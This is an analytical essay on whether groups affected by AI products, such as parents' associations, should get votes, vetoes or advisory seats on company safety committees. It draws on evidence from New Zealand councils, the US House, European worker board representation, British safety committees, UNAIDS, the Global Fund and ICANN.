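In June 2026 New Zealand's government announced that only elected members would vote on council committees. In a letter to mayors, *Council Committee voting to be restricted to elected members* (2026), it accepted that outside advisers were useful but objected that they were not accountable to voters. The government at first exempted Houkura, but in September it extended the ban to the board's members, citing fairness and consistency in *More improvements to strengthen Local Govt Act* (2026). The board keeps its advisory role.

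Houkura's chair, David Taipari, complained in Te Ao Māori News' *Houkura says Government voting rights ban unfairly targets Māori participation* (2026) that the change came without meaningful consultation. Auckland's mayor, Wayne Brown, said the board had improved the council's decisions over 16 years and told the government to "butt out", although the ban was meant to protect the accountability of elected officials like him. His support makes it hard to argue that the city's elected leaders wanted the board's votes removed, though it does not prove that those votes mattered.

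Some limited votes survived. In the Taranaki region, three 2016 laws settling historical claims under the treaty give local iwi (tribes) three representatives on two council committees. Te Ao Māori News' *Treaty settlements preserve iwi votes on Taranaki committees* (2026) reports that these members keep their votes, while appointees of the farmers' organisation Federated Farmers to the same council's committees lose theirs. The settlements bar any change to the committees that would diminish the nature of the iwi's representation. Houkura's votes rested on an ordinary Act and will have lasted about 16 years when the ban takes effect. A vote that an AI company creates in its own rules would be easier still to remove, unless a contract or a law protected it.

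### Territorial delegates in the US House of Representatives

Washington, D.C. and the US territories send delegates to the House of Representatives (Puerto Rico's is called the resident commissioner). They can speak, introduce bills and vote in ordinary committees, but they cannot vote when the House decides whether to pass a bill. In 1993 the House let them vote in the Committee of the Whole, the form in which all members meet to debate and amend bills, but if the delegates' votes decided the result, the House had to vote again immediately without them. The text of the rule, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deschler-Brown Precedents, Volume 14, Chapter 30*, allows no debate between the two votes.

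Suppose an amendment passes 214–210 with five delegates voting in favour. Without them it would have lost 209–210, so the House votes again. If the same 214–210 total had included three delegates in favour and two against, the amendment would have passed 211–208 without them, and the result would stand.

Under this design, the delegates' votes count unless they would decide the outcome. Robert Michel, the Republican leader, and 12 other members sued to have the rule declared unconstitutional. The Congressional Research Service's *Parliamentary Rights of the Delegates and Resident Commissioner from Puerto Rico* (2015) explains that the courts upheld it because of the automatic second vote, which left the delegates with no power, in Banzhaf's sense, over the final outcome.

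The second vote was seldom necessary. The research service found three cases in the Congress of 1993–94, none in 2007–08 and one in 2009–10. A bloc of five delegates would have been decisive much more often, about 19% of the time, if all 435 full members had voted at random rather than with their parties.

The votes may still have been useful, because they put the delegates' positions on record beside everyone else's and a member could in theory change sides in the second vote. The House has more than once withdrawn and restored the delegates' right to cast these votes. Delegates had it in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Voting Procedures* (2023).

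New Zealand's government objected that committee appointees were unelected. American delegates are elected by people who live under the laws Congress passes, but the Constitution gives House seats to the states. An affected group's representatives can therefore be democratically accountable and still have no vote that affects the outcome.

### Who decides whether a matter is in scope

Suppose the product team wants the chatbot to send messages at two in the morning. The association says this affects minors, so its two representatives should vote. The team calls it a marketing question. Four of the seven ordinary members favour the messages and three oppose them. The messages lose by four votes to five if the matter is in scope, and win by four to three if it is not.

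If the seven decide scope by majority vote, the four can rule the matter out of scope and win. Whenever the representatives' votes would let a minority of three win, the majority of the seven has both a reason to exclude the representatives and the votes to do it. The pair's power then falls from 0.55 to zero, even though the list hasn't changed.

In Germany, outsiders decide whether a dispute is covered. A conciliation committee first rules on whether it has authority, and the labour courts have the last word. A court will refuse to set up the committee only if the matter is obviously outside its authority, so doubtful cases go ahead. In the US House, the clerks can mostly settle the question by arithmetic, counting the votes with and without the delegates.

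Auckland's arrangement left more room for argument because almost anything a city does touches natural or physical resources, the area in which the board's role was guaranteed. The mayor has the power to set up committees, and the council controlled the board's role on committees outside that area. In Kvigstad's *Councillor pushes for IMSB powers on committee*, councillor Chris Darby objects that the terms of reference curtail the board's participation. The council can also make a decision at its governing body, where the board has no vote.

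Even a representative with an undisputed vote can lose through procedure. In June 2024 Auckland's appointments committee met to choose a chair for Watercare, the city's water company. Houkura had a member on the committee and another on the selection panel, which unanimously recommended a candidate who identified as Māori. With eight of its 11 members present, the committee passed a councillor's amendment replacing the candidate with Geoff Hunt, whom the panel had interviewed but not recommended.

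Taipari objected that the council's rules forbade an amendment whose only effect was to defeat the original motion. Houkura went to court on this and two other grounds. In *Houkura Independent Māori Statutory Board v Auckland Council*, the judge, Wilkinson-Smith (2024), accepted that a few councillors had planned the move but rejected the objection, because the purpose of the item was to appoint a chair and the amendment still did that. Houkura could at least take the question to court, because the Act makes it a legal body separate from the council. Two parents on a company committee would instead need a right to arbitration in their terms of appointment.

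A company could adopt three rules to protect a vote limited to listed matters. If it was unclear whether an item was on the list, it would count as listed until an outside arbitrator ruled on it, within perhaps five working days. If a proposal mixed listed and unlisted matters, representatives would vote on all of it unless the company split it. The company would pay the arbitrator, as German employers pay for conciliation. It could reasonably limit the number of challenges each year, since representatives also have an incentive to claim that every matter affects minors.

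### Which AI safety decisions suit a limited vote

A limited vote works best when the people who bear the effects form a group that can choose representatives, and when they know something relevant that the other voters do not. AI safety decisions differ a good deal on both counts:

| Decision | Who bears the effects | Suitable right for affected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of the company's own staff | Employees, whom the company can list | Co-determination, with arbitration if the sides disagree |
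| Release of a companion feature | Users and their families, only some of whom anyone can list | A vote on protections for minors, and perhaps a power to delay the launch |
| The level of catastrophic risk the company will accept | Potentially everyone | A public decision by a legislature or regulator, with advice from affected groups |
| Handling of dangerous-capability tests | Potentially everyone, but few people can safely see the details | A vote on who checks the tests and what the public learns, but not on the test material |

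Workplace monitoring is the easiest case because employees know what it is like to work under the software, and an election among them costs little. The release of the companion feature is a harder case because an association of parents speaks for only some families, and many adults may want a product that parents would rather not see. Letting the association vote only on protections for minors would limit it to the subject on which it has the strongest claim to a vote.

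Setting a risk threshold requires both an estimate of the risk and a judgement about whether it is acceptable. Specialists are better placed to estimate that a model has, say, a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping someone cause a disaster within a year, but they have no special authority on whether that chance is acceptable, which is a value judgement. Although this seems to favour giving the public a vote, everyone is affected, and two members of a company committee cannot hold a meaningful mandate from eight billion people. The better objection to leaving this decision with a company is that it belongs with public institutions, not that the company has picked the wrong committee.

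Dangerous-capability tests examine whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, for example, or make a biological weapon. Representatives who vote on how a particular test is run have to see material that may be dangerous to share, and they will seldom have the training to assess it. They need much less access to vote on which independent testers to use or how soon the company must tell regulators about an alarming result.

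### The case for votes

Many political theorists hold the all-affected principle, that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. A company that releases a chatbot imposes that decision on families who had no part in it. If the directors may weigh those families' interests against revenue, the families can fairly ask why only people with an interest in the revenue have votes.

The principle must define who counts as affected. The political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that this depends on which options are being considered, which in turn depends on who is already deciding. Taken strictly, he argued, the principle would give practically everyone a vote on practically everything. A threshold makes it more manageable. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on evaluating AI models, counts as legitimate stakeholders those whose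 welfare, rights or responsibilities are materially affected by a system's decision. "Materially" excludes someone who is only annoyed by a chatbot's advertising. But the definition covers institutional roles and authority as well as harm, so the company's own managers would also qualify, and it does not specify how many votes each stakeholder should have.

Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in their 2010 article *Democracy and Proportionality* that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it. People with equal stakes should therefore have equal power, and someone with nothing at stake should have none.

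A simple mathematical argument supports this. Suppose each of the seven ordinary members would lose one unit of well-being if the company restricted the feature, while each of the two families the representatives speak for would lose five if it did not. With one vote each, release wins 7–2, and the families lose ten units to spare the members a loss of seven. If votes are proportional to stakes, restriction wins 10–7. In general, when each person votes for the option they would gain from and has votes in proportion to that gain, the option with the larger total gain wins.

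A limited vote is a crude way to give people power in proportion to their stakes, because it gives a group power only where its stakes are high. Stakes are hard to measure, and anyone whose votes depend on them has a reason to exaggerate them, just as advisers do when nobody can check their claims. The company can exaggerate too. If it says that a restriction would cost its shareholders $10 million, a strict calculation might give the shareholders more votes than the parents. Proportional power supports affected groups only if the people who set the weights compare harm to a teenager with shareholders' financial losses in a way that those groups would accept.

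The most practical argument for giving representatives a vote is that a vote does not depend on persuasion. Advice conveys the least information when a group's interests differ most from the company's, but a vote counts the same whether or not the directors believe the person casting it. Having a vote may also improve the discussion, since members who need two more votes have to find out what the two representatives want.

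### The case against votes

Critics' first concern is that the representatives may lack expertise. Suppose each of the seven members independently has a 70% chance of making the right call on a technical question. Their majority will then be right 87% of the time. Adding two representatives who are only guessing, and requiring five votes out of nine, lowers that figure only slightly, to 84%. If the representatives also have a 70% chance of being right, it rises to 90%. The assumption of independence favours the critics, because seven colleagues who share a blind spot provide far fewer than seven independent opinions. An outsider who knows what teenagers' nights are like may then add more than another engineer would.

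A need for expertise does not justify excluding all outsiders, since some of them are experts. The Spinoff's *Unelected members are being banned from voting on councils* explains that councils often appoint accountants to their audit committees, and that the Audit Office recommends an independent chair for these committees. New Zealand's ban on voting by unelected council members removes the votes of these accountants as well as those of iwi representatives.

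A conflict of interest is harder to avoid. Committees normally ask members to stand aside when they have an interest in the result, but an affected group's interest is the reason it has a seat. The usual rule would exclude the parents from every vote they were appointed to cast. A better rule distinguishes interests that a representative shares with the group from private benefits. Parents could vote on a nightly limit, but not on a grant from the company to their own association. Committees should judge the interests of directors who hold shares by the same standard.

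Votes can also slow a company down, because it has to circulate papers earlier and explain them to people with other jobs. Some delay is intended, since the company might otherwise have released the feature before anyone asked about sleep. But delaying a safety fix harms people, so votes need the same emergency exception as notice periods.

The democratic objection applies mostly to public bodies. Simon Watts, then New Zealand's minister for local government, argued in the New Zealand Government's *Bill passed to get councils back to basics* (2026) that voting rights should belong to people who are "elected and accountable to their communities". If an appointee's vote defeats a policy that most elected councillors support, residents who dislike the result cannot vote the appointee out. The objection is serious, and supporters of affected groups would raise it themselves if a council gave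 two binding votes to property developers.

The case for banning outside members from voting is less convincing when the committee only makes recommendations, because their votes are not binding. Iwi and smaller kinship groups nominate eight of the nine outside members on the Far North District Council's committee for Māori relationships. The council asked the minister to let the outside members keep their votes, and its deputy mayor, Chicky Rudkin, said that elected councillors always take the final decision, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Far North Council seeks exemption to retain iwi voting rights* (2026).

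People disagree about whether such votes matter. Invercargill's council decided not to seek an exception, although its staff and the local Māori council recommended one. Te Ao Māori News' *Council ignores staff, mana whenua advice on voting rights* (2026) reports two opposing views. Ian Pottinger, a councillor, called the outside members' votes "absolutely irrelevant" because those members had none at full council. Mike Bain, the Māori representative who was about to lose his vote, said that voting in committee helped get recommendations to full council. The ban protected voters from nothing if Pottinger is right, but if the votes had some influence, as Bain suggested, his group had a reason to want them and the minister had a reason to object. Nobody seems to have compared the committees' recommendations with and without the outside votes.

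The democratic argument against binding votes has little force inside an AI company. The public does not elect the directors, so giving parents two votes takes no power from anyone voters could remove. Shareholders can object that they chose the board, but the people affected by its decisions had no say in who the shareholders are. At a regulator, elected politicians usually appoint the decision-makers and can change the law, so giving a private organisation a binding vote there needs a stronger justification.

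### Vetoes and delaying vetoes

A veto lets its holder block a decision that everyone else supports. Suppose the association's two representatives have no votes on the safety committee but can jointly veto anything that affects minors, and the seven ordinary members decide by majority. The veto is decisive whenever the seven approve a motion, which happens half the time under random voting. This is slightly less than the 0.55 for two ordinary votes, but it does not fall when the members vote together:

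| How the seven ordinary members vote | Power of two votes used as a bloc | Power of a joint veto |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Four always together, three independently | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| All together | 0 | 0.50 |

A permanent minority is therefore much safer with a veto than with votes, but a veto can only block changes. The parents could stop a new companion feature, but they could not make the company repair the midnight counter in a feature already on sale. They might also block an improvement, such as an age check that the safety team wants and the association considers intrusive. Two ordinary votes could help pass the repair if three of the seven already supported it.

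Giving more groups a veto also means more proposals are blocked. If five groups each have a veto and each independently accepts 90% of proposals, only 59% of proposals get past all five. Some of the blocked proposals will deserve to fail, but others may fail because one group wants a concession on something unrelated, as Henare's threat in Auckland suggests.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, propose a veto for communities at risk from military and surveillance uses of AI. The veto would cover the transfer and deployment of research, but not the research itself or its publication. A body could use it only for defined reasons, such as credible evidence that a military will adopt the system, surveillance aimed at marginalised groups, or breaches of international law. Decisions would be made collectively, with a right of appeal and protection against retaliation.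 In decisions about surveillance systems, representatives of the people under surveillance would have as much power as the technical experts.

Much of this would not need new laws, because universities could write the veto into their contracts and funders could make it a condition of grants. Limiting the veto to defined reasons would prevent a community from blocking a project just because it disliked the researchers. But every dispute would then centre on whether the veto applied. For example, a university that wanted a defence contract could accept the veto in principle and argue that the military use was not yet credible.

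Sahoo and colleagues support the proposal with a small mathematical model in which responsibility becomes harder to enforce as more organisations share it. With six organisations and the paper's default values, only about 13% of responsibility is enforceable, and competition leaves voluntary restraint at 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a veto, enforceability rises to 100% and restraint rises to whatever level the veto requires. But the model assumes both improvements, so it illustrates the argument without testing it. A real veto body might be slow, timid or influenced by its funder. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge the risk of capture and call for studies of actual veto decisions.

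Some of their historical comparisons fit better than others. The review boards that approve research on human subjects are a fairly close precedent, because they can stop a study before it starts and, in the United States, must include someone from outside the institution. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities and reports what it finds. Its reports can lead governments to act, but it cannot itself stop a state from building a weapon.

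A veto that only delays a decision is a compromise. Britain's unelected House of Lords can hold up most bills for about a year, after which the elected House of Commons can pass them without its consent. This meets much of the democratic objection because the elected side still decides, and the delay gives it time to reconsider and the public time to notice.

Suppose the parents' association can delay the companion feature by three months. If releasing it in March instead of June is worth $2 million to the company, as in the earlier example, the company will accept a change that costs less than $2 million to avoid the wait. It would probably agree to a nightly limit that costs $500,000. It would wait until June rather than keep all minors off the product, which would cost $10 million. With an absolute veto, the association could demand changes that cost the company almost as much as the whole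 feature is worth.

The company can weaken a delaying veto by bringing the proposal to the committee three months early, which is little burden if the engineers are still working. This partly helps the parents, because they would see the design while it is still easy to change. The veto is strongest just before a launch the company has already advertised and weakest when the company has no deadline. It should not apply to security repairs or the removal of a harmful feature, because a three-month delay would hurt the people the association represents.

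## What changed elsewhere when groups gained seats or votes

AI governance bodies are too new for researchers to have compared those that seat affected groups with those that don't, but older institutions have longer records. British factories have had joint safety committees for decades, and several European countries have put workers on company boards. Two global health bodies and the organisation that runs the internet's naming system have also given seats to people they affect, some with votes and some without.

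### Workplace safety committees

Workplace safety committees are the closest match to AI safety in subject, because they bring together people who may get hurt and the managers who control the danger. In Britain in 1990, only unionised workforces had a right to demand such a committee, though employers without a union could set one up voluntarily.

Reilly et al. (1995), in *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries*, used a national survey from 1990 to ask whether it mattered who chose the workers' side. They sorted 432 private manufacturing sites into eight arrangements and allowed for each site's size, industry, region and mix of workers. Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004), in *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*, later tried to reproduce the result from the same survey. The table compares their estimates of yearly injuries per 1,000 employees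 for four of the arrangements:

| How the site handled safety | Reilly et al. | Nichols and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Managers alone | 10.6 | 5.1 |
| Safety committee, unions chose all employee members | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Safety committee, unions chose some | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Safety committee, unions chose none | 5.7 | 4.1 |

Even at face value, the 1995 figures are better evidence for having a safety committee than for letting unions choose its members. British safety authorities cited them for years as evidence that a union-appointed committee halves injuries, but the estimate's standard error is compatible with a reduction of anything from about 20% to 71%. Committees with no union appointees also did nearly as well as those the unions had filled, while mixed committees did worst and were not statistically distinguishable from managers alone. The study argued for extending committees to non-union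 workplaces.

Most of the effect disappears in the second column. Nichols and colleagues ended up with 436 sites because the original article did not fully explain how the sites were sorted. Their estimate for union-appointed committees is compatible with anything from 34% fewer injuries to 20% more. They attributed the difference to the original model, which used 42 variables to explain injuries at 432 sites, leaving some categories with 13 sites or fewer. Moving a few sites between categories could change the result.

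They then compared sites that had any joint arrangement with sites that had none. In the 1990 data, sites with one had 2.9 injuries per 1,000 employees and the others had 3.4, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Data from 288 sites in 1998 showed a reduction of 0.7 from a rate of 16.3, which could easily have been chance. The later survey counted more kinds of injury, so the two rates are not comparable. They concluded only that employers should not leave safety to management alone.

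In *Trade unions, institutional mediation and industrial safety* (2007), the same researchers, Nichols, Walters and Tasiran, noted that most earlier analyses of these surveys had failed to link unions with fewer injuries. *The Union Effect*, a guide from the TUC, Britain's trade union federation, says the article shows lower injury rates where unions are represented, and still cites the 1995 study as well.

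#### Why dangerous workplaces have more committees

Comparisons like these face a selection problem, because workers are more likely to demand a committee where the work is dangerous. Suppose a foundry would have 20 injuries per 1,000 workers without a committee, and a committee cuts that to 14. A nearby packaging plant has 10 and no committee, because its workers never felt the need for one. Someone comparing the two would conclude that committees raise injuries by 40%, even though the foundry's committee cut its injuries by 30%.

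Litwin (2000), in *Trade unions and industrial injury in Great Britain*, found in the 1998 survey that unions gravitated to accident-prone workplaces and then reduced injuries there. Reporting can also hide a committee's effect, because a committee that encourages people to report burns and falls can raise the recorded rate while making the site safer. A 2001 analysis by Fenn and Ashby, which Nichols and colleagues cite, found more reported injuries and illnesses where joint arrangements existed. Selection can also make a committee look more effective than it is, since a careful employer may set one up and would have had few accidents anyway.

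Nichols and colleagues tried to correct for selection by using average pay, among other things, to predict which sites would have joint arrangements. After the correction, they estimated a large difference, with 26 injuries per 1,000 employees at sites with joint arrangements and 36 at sites without. But the method works only if pay has no other connection with injuries, and badly paid jobs may be more dangerous for other reasons.

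Case studies help explain why the presence of a committee predicts so little. Walters and Nichols (2006), in *Representation and consultation on health and safety in chemicals*, examined five cases in an industry where representation should have worked well. They thought joint arrangements improved safety, but worker representation in all five cases fell short of what the regulations had led them to expect. Managers' commitment and capacity limited what it could achieve. A survey that records only whether a committee exists would not distinguish an active committee from a neglected one.

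An AI company's advisory council would raise the same selection problem, since companies tend to appoint advisers after a scandal or before a risky launch. A comparison of companies with and without councils could then make the councils look harmful. The worst AI accidents may also be too rare to count in the way factory injuries are counted. Suppose ten companies each face a 1% chance of a disaster every year, and councils would halve it. The chance of ten years without a disaster at any of them would rise from 37% to 61%, so ten such years would be weak evidence that the councils had worked. Researchers would learn more from frequent events, such as delayed launches, repaired safeguards and reported near misses.

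### Workers on company boards

Laws that apply to only some firms partly solve the selection problem, because the firms did not choose whether to have representatives. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) studies a Finnish law that, from 1991, gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation. Each firm could negotiate the form of representation with its workers. If they failed to agree, the workers could claim a fifth of the seats on a board or management group that the firm chose.

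Most of these seats carried no vote. In a 1992 survey of Finnish firms, about 70% of those with employee representatives had put them on the management team, where fewer than 2% of the representatives could vote. Representatives on boards of directors usually could vote, but there were far fewer of them. Even representatives with full rights had no say over pay, strikes or the choice of managers.

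Harju and colleagues compared firms with 150–250 employees in 1988 to firms with 50–149, and followed both groups until 1997. Before the law, the two groups had developed similarly. Afterwards, output per worker rose about 7% more in the larger firms, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 14%. The share of workers who left for non-employment, which mostly means layoffs, fell by 2.2 percentage points from about 15.5%, with a standard error of 0.7.

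The layoff result survived a correction for testing many outcomes, but the productivity result did not. The layoff estimate also depends on comparing each firm with its own past. Without that adjustment, the reduction was at most 0.6 points and could have been due to chance. However, many firms grew or shrank across the threshold after 1988, which blurred the comparison. Allowing for this raises the estimated effect on layoffs to 5.7 points.

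Long sick leave, the outcome closest to safety, hardly changed. About 7.5% of older workers in the larger firms took sick leave of more than ten working days in 1990, and the law reduced this by an estimated 0.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.3. This is fairly good evidence against a large improvement in health, although long sick leave is a crude measure that does not capture near misses or minor injuries.

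Before 1994, German workers elected a third of the supervisory board in nearly all stock corporations, whatever their size. This board appoints and monitors the executives, and worker directors have the same vote as other members. A reform then abolished the requirement for smaller companies registered on or after 10 August 1994, but older ones had to keep their worker directors. Politicians agreed on this compromise at the last minute, so founders had little chance to time their registration around it.

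*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) compared companies registered in the two years before the cutoff with those registered in the two years after. It checked the results against limited liability companies of the same ages, whose rules had not changed. Worker directors had no measurable effect on pay. They also did not drive away investment, contrary to some economists' predictions, and companies that had them owned somewhat more capital.

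France provides a test in a country where unions and employers get on much worse. Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke (2025), in *A Seat at the Table*, studied a 2015 law that required firms with at least 1,000 employees to appoint one or two worker directors with full votes. The three reforms compare as follows:

| | Finland | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the representatives vote? | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
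| Firms compared | 150–250 employees with 50–149 | Registered just before the cutoff with just after | 1,000–1,250 employees with 750–999, and narrower ranges |
| Pay with representation | 1.6% higher, give or take two points | 0.4–2.3% higher, and unlikely to be more than 4% | From 0.1% lower to 2.4% higher, mostly within chance |
| Job security | Fewer layoffs | Not a main outcome of the study | Fewer fixed-term contracts |

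The pay figures for Finland and Germany adjust for changes in who works at the firm, while the French figures are average hourly wages. In France, the share of fixed-term contracts fell from about 5% by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points in five of six estimates. In the sixth, it fell by a statistically insignificant 0.4 points.

#### Why the effects are small

*Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) suggests that worker directors achieve little because they have little power. They are almost always a minority, so the shareholders' directors can outvote them. In Finland, Harju and colleagues surveyed 111 worker representatives in 2020, and fewer than 5% thought they could influence decisions about production, outsourcing or investment. One said everything came to the meetings "already decided".

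On pay, though, the German and French directors did no better than the Finnish representatives, which suggests that the lack of a vote was not the main obstacle. Votes may still be useful. The German directors had only a minority of the votes, which a united majority can always defeat, so their result is little evidence of what workers would do with half the board.

Workers may also have had influence before the law gave them a seat. In a European survey, 64% of managers in firms without formal representatives reported consulting workers, compared with 80% in firms that had them. If most firms already listen, a formal seat can add only a little. The French study weakens this explanation, since the effects were still modest even though labor relations in France are more hostile. The explanation would also apply much less to AI companies and the public, because workers can talk to their supervisors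 every day, while a parent worried about a chatbot has only a feedback form. A formal seat could therefore add more for outsiders than it did for Finnish workers.

The researchers may also have measured the wrong thing. Wages are convenient to study because they are in the official records, but supervisory boards do not set them directly. The Finnish representatives said their most important goals were good working conditions and avoiding layoffs. The reform seems to have reduced layoffs, which representatives discussed with managers, while it did much less for pay, on which they had no say. An evaluation of the parents' association based on the chatbot company's profits could easily find no effect, even if the association had persuaded the company to stop the 2 a.m. messages.

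One theory is that layoffs fell because managers shared more information with workers. When managers say that orders have collapsed, workers may suspect a bluff, and a representative who has seen the order book can tell them whether it is true. The two sides can then look for savings other than layoffs, such as moving people between departments. Pay did not fall in the Finnish firms, so workers do not seem to have accepted lower wages in exchange for job security.

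An AI company could use advisers in the same way. It could show the parents' association its trial data so that they could agree on a narrower restriction than either would have trusted without the data. But Finnish workers and managers both needed the firm to survive a severe recession, when unemployment rose from 3.5% to about 16.5%. Parents do not depend on the chatbot company for a living, and many would be content if the company removed the feature.

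### UNAIDS and the Global Fund

UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV and AIDS, was the first UN body to reserve seats for non-governmental organisations (NGOs) on its governing board, the Programme Coordinating Board (PCB). According to the UNAIDS PCB NGO Delegation, which holds those seats, the board has 38 members: 22 states, 11 UN organisations that sponsor the programme, and five NGOs. Neither the sponsors nor the NGOs have full voting rights. The NGOs can speak and propose decisions to the board, which gives them some control over the agenda that most non-voting members lack.

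An independent review in 2006 recommended that the NGO delegation have "full and equal voting, speaking, and chairing rights", according to a UNAIDS board paper. Nearly twenty years later, the delegation still has no full vote.

The UNAIDS PCB NGO Delegation's *Terms of Reference NGO Delegation* (2024) makes sitting delegates responsible for calling for nominations and selecting new members. Governments therefore cannot fill the delegation with friendly organisations, but people living with HIV also cannot vote its members out.

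The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria works in the same field but gives affected people a vote. Its board has 20 voting seats, split equally between a donor group and a group made up mostly of countries that receive grants. The second group includes seven governments, two NGO delegations and one delegation of communities living with the three diseases. The communities delegation had no vote when the Fund started work in 2002 and gained one in 2004.

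If the Fund's board cannot reach consensus, a motion needs two thirds of the votes in each group. When all ten members of the second group are present, the motion needs seven of their votes, so the seven governments can carry it without the three civil society delegations. If one government sides with the three delegations, the four can block it. A single delegation's vote is therefore most useful for building alliances, and the donors have reason to consult that delegation when the governments disagree.

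In 2007 the Global Fund's board encouraged countries to name both a government body and a non-governmental one to manage each set of grants. Civil society delegations had pressed for a larger role for non-governmental groups, and the decision directed money towards organisations like their own. Their votes might have helped to produce this change, but donors also had reasons to want a channel that bypassed weak or corrupt ministries. The Fund's first five-year evaluation, completed in 2009, criticised its governance for developing slowly and without enough strategy. It assessed the board as a whole and did not estimate the effect of the communities' vote.

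The Fund's rules for national committees may matter more than the seat in Geneva. A country that applies for money normally needs a committee that includes people living with the diseases, and each non-governmental constituency must choose its own members through a documented process. A government that ignores these rules risks losing its eligibility for grants. Few AI companies face a comparable penalty for picking their own advisers.

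#### Both bodies under financial pressure

In December 2025, UN Deputy Secretary-General Amina Mohammed defended a proposal to close UNAIDS by the end of 2026 (*Deputy Secretary-General, Addressing UNAIDS Programme Coordination Board, Highlights Transition Strategy*). She said her discussions with the NGO delegation and others had left her increasingly reassured about the plan.

The UNAIDS board voted unanimously against closing the programme on 26 October 2026. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that the programme will keep its mandate with a smaller secretariat, and that the NGO delegation will nominate two community representatives to the team planning the change. The head of UNAIDS thanked activists, governments and donors for campaigning to save it.

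The five NGOs might have influenced this decision through that campaign, but having votes would not have changed the outcome because the states were unanimous. In general, if the five had votes and always voted together, they would decide about 71% of the board's motions if the 22 states voted at random. It is also unclear how many governments would have opposed closure without hearing from the NGOs.

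A lack of money now limits UNAIDS more than its voting rules do. Its secretariat has shrunk from 608 staff to 294, according to UA.News' *UNAIDS board rejects winding down programme, backs transformation*. The secretariat also helps pay for NGOs to participate, and Devex's *UNAIDS funding shortfall disrupts NGO work* described how funding shortages threatened their participation.

Funding also limits what affected communities can do with their votes at the Global Fund. At the Fund's pledging summit in November 2025, donors promised $11.34 billion against a target of $18 billion. Communities can vote on how to divide the smaller budget but cannot make donors enlarge it. The Global Fund is also hard to compare with UNAIDS, because the Fund pays out billions while UNAIDS mainly coordinates and campaigns. Any difference in their decisions could come from the different work they do.

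The health boards are a better guide to designing seats on AI governance bodies than to predicting the effects of those seats, because people living with HIV had decades of organised activism behind them when they took seats alongside governments. Teenagers who use chatbots and job applicants rejected by software have no such movement.

### ICANN's user director

ICANN is a non-profit that coordinates the internet's naming system, including deciding which endings, such as .org, can exist. In 2000 it let internet users elect five of its directors in a worldwide online vote, and about 34,000 people took part. It abolished these elections two years later and gave users an advisory body instead, the At-Large Advisory Committee, which sent a non-voting liaison to the board.

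A working group that reviewed the committee recommended replacing the liaison with two voting directors. The board agreed to one, and Sébastien Bachollet, who had long been active in the user community, took the seat at the end of 2010. This is the change that many holders of non-voting seats want, and ICANN otherwise stayed much the same.

ICANN's user community gained one of the board's 16 votes. If the other 15 directors voted at random and a motion needed nine votes, the user director would decide the outcome about 20% of the time. The real figure is probably much lower, since directors discuss proposals beforehand and often agree. No study seems to have compared ICANN's decisions before and after the change, or to have identified a decision that this vote decided.

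The user community also gave up a liaison who could openly argue for users. ICANN's bylaws require directors to act in the interests of ICANN as a whole, not as representatives of the groups that selected them, so the director has to weigh users' interests against everybody else's. The advisory committee can still advocate for users by sending the board its own advice. An affected group that exchanges a non-voting seat for a directorship should check whether the director would be allowed to act as its representative.

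Governments have kept their non-voting liaison on ICANN's board, and they have sometimes been very influential. In 2012 Amazon applied for the domain ending .amazon, which Brazil and Peru opposed because they share the Amazon region. An expert dismissed a formal objection to the application, but ICANN's committee of governments had advised the board by consensus in 2013 to reject it, and the board did so in 2014. An independent panel later criticised the board for relying on that advice without properly examining the reasons for it. Amazon got the ending in 2020.

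ICANN's bylaws help explain this influence. They require the board to explain any departure from governments' advice and to try to find a solution with them. Since 2016, the board has also needed a 60% vote to reject governments' consensus advice. An AI company could give its advisory council the same rights without giving it a vote. The rules alone would probably achieve less there, because the company would have less to fear from a parents' association than ICANN has from governments, which can pass laws about the internet.

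### How much the vote itself adds

None of these cases isolates the effect of a vote as well as the yearly rotation of votes at the US central bank does. Finland and Germany differ in much more than voting rights, and ICANN changed only one seat on one board. Still, none of these cases provides clear evidence that a minority vote changed an organisation's decisions. A vote at the central bank may count because the chair wants a consensus, but a worker director facing a united majority of shareholders' directors has much less to bargain with.

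A better mandate does not seem to make up for this. German workers elect their directors, who therefore have a stronger mandate than almost any adviser to an AI company, but the workers' pay was still no higher. The 1995 safety study found little difference between committees filled by unions and other committees. How a group selects its representatives may matter more for AI, because the people affected disagree more than workmates do. Some teenagers, for example, want the chatbot available all night. These studies measured average pay and total injuries, so they would not show whether a badly chosen representative had favoured one part of the group over another.

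The evidence is strongest for access to information, though it is mixed. Finland's 1991 reform mostly gave workers access to managers and their plans, and was followed by fewer layoffs. In 2008 Finland extended another kind of representation, with rights to information and consultation, to firms with 20–29 employees. Harju and colleagues found small effects at most, apart from somewhat better relations between workers and managers. In these small firms, representatives got much of the information only if they asked for it, and workers probably knew a lot about the business already. A parents' association with a right to ask for data may also have trouble getting what it needs by asking, because it won't know which trials the company has run.

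AI companies could produce better evidence than any of these institutions, because one company makes many similar decisions. Suppose the chatbot company plans 100 product changes that affect minors over two years. It could send a random half to its youth council before deciding, excluding from the trial any change dangerous enough to always need review. If the company altered or dropped 30% of the plans the council reviewed and 10% of the others, the difference would be unlikely to be chance. The company could then repeat the trial, first giving the council's representatives a vote and then instead giving them a budget for their own technical staff, to see which changed more decisions.
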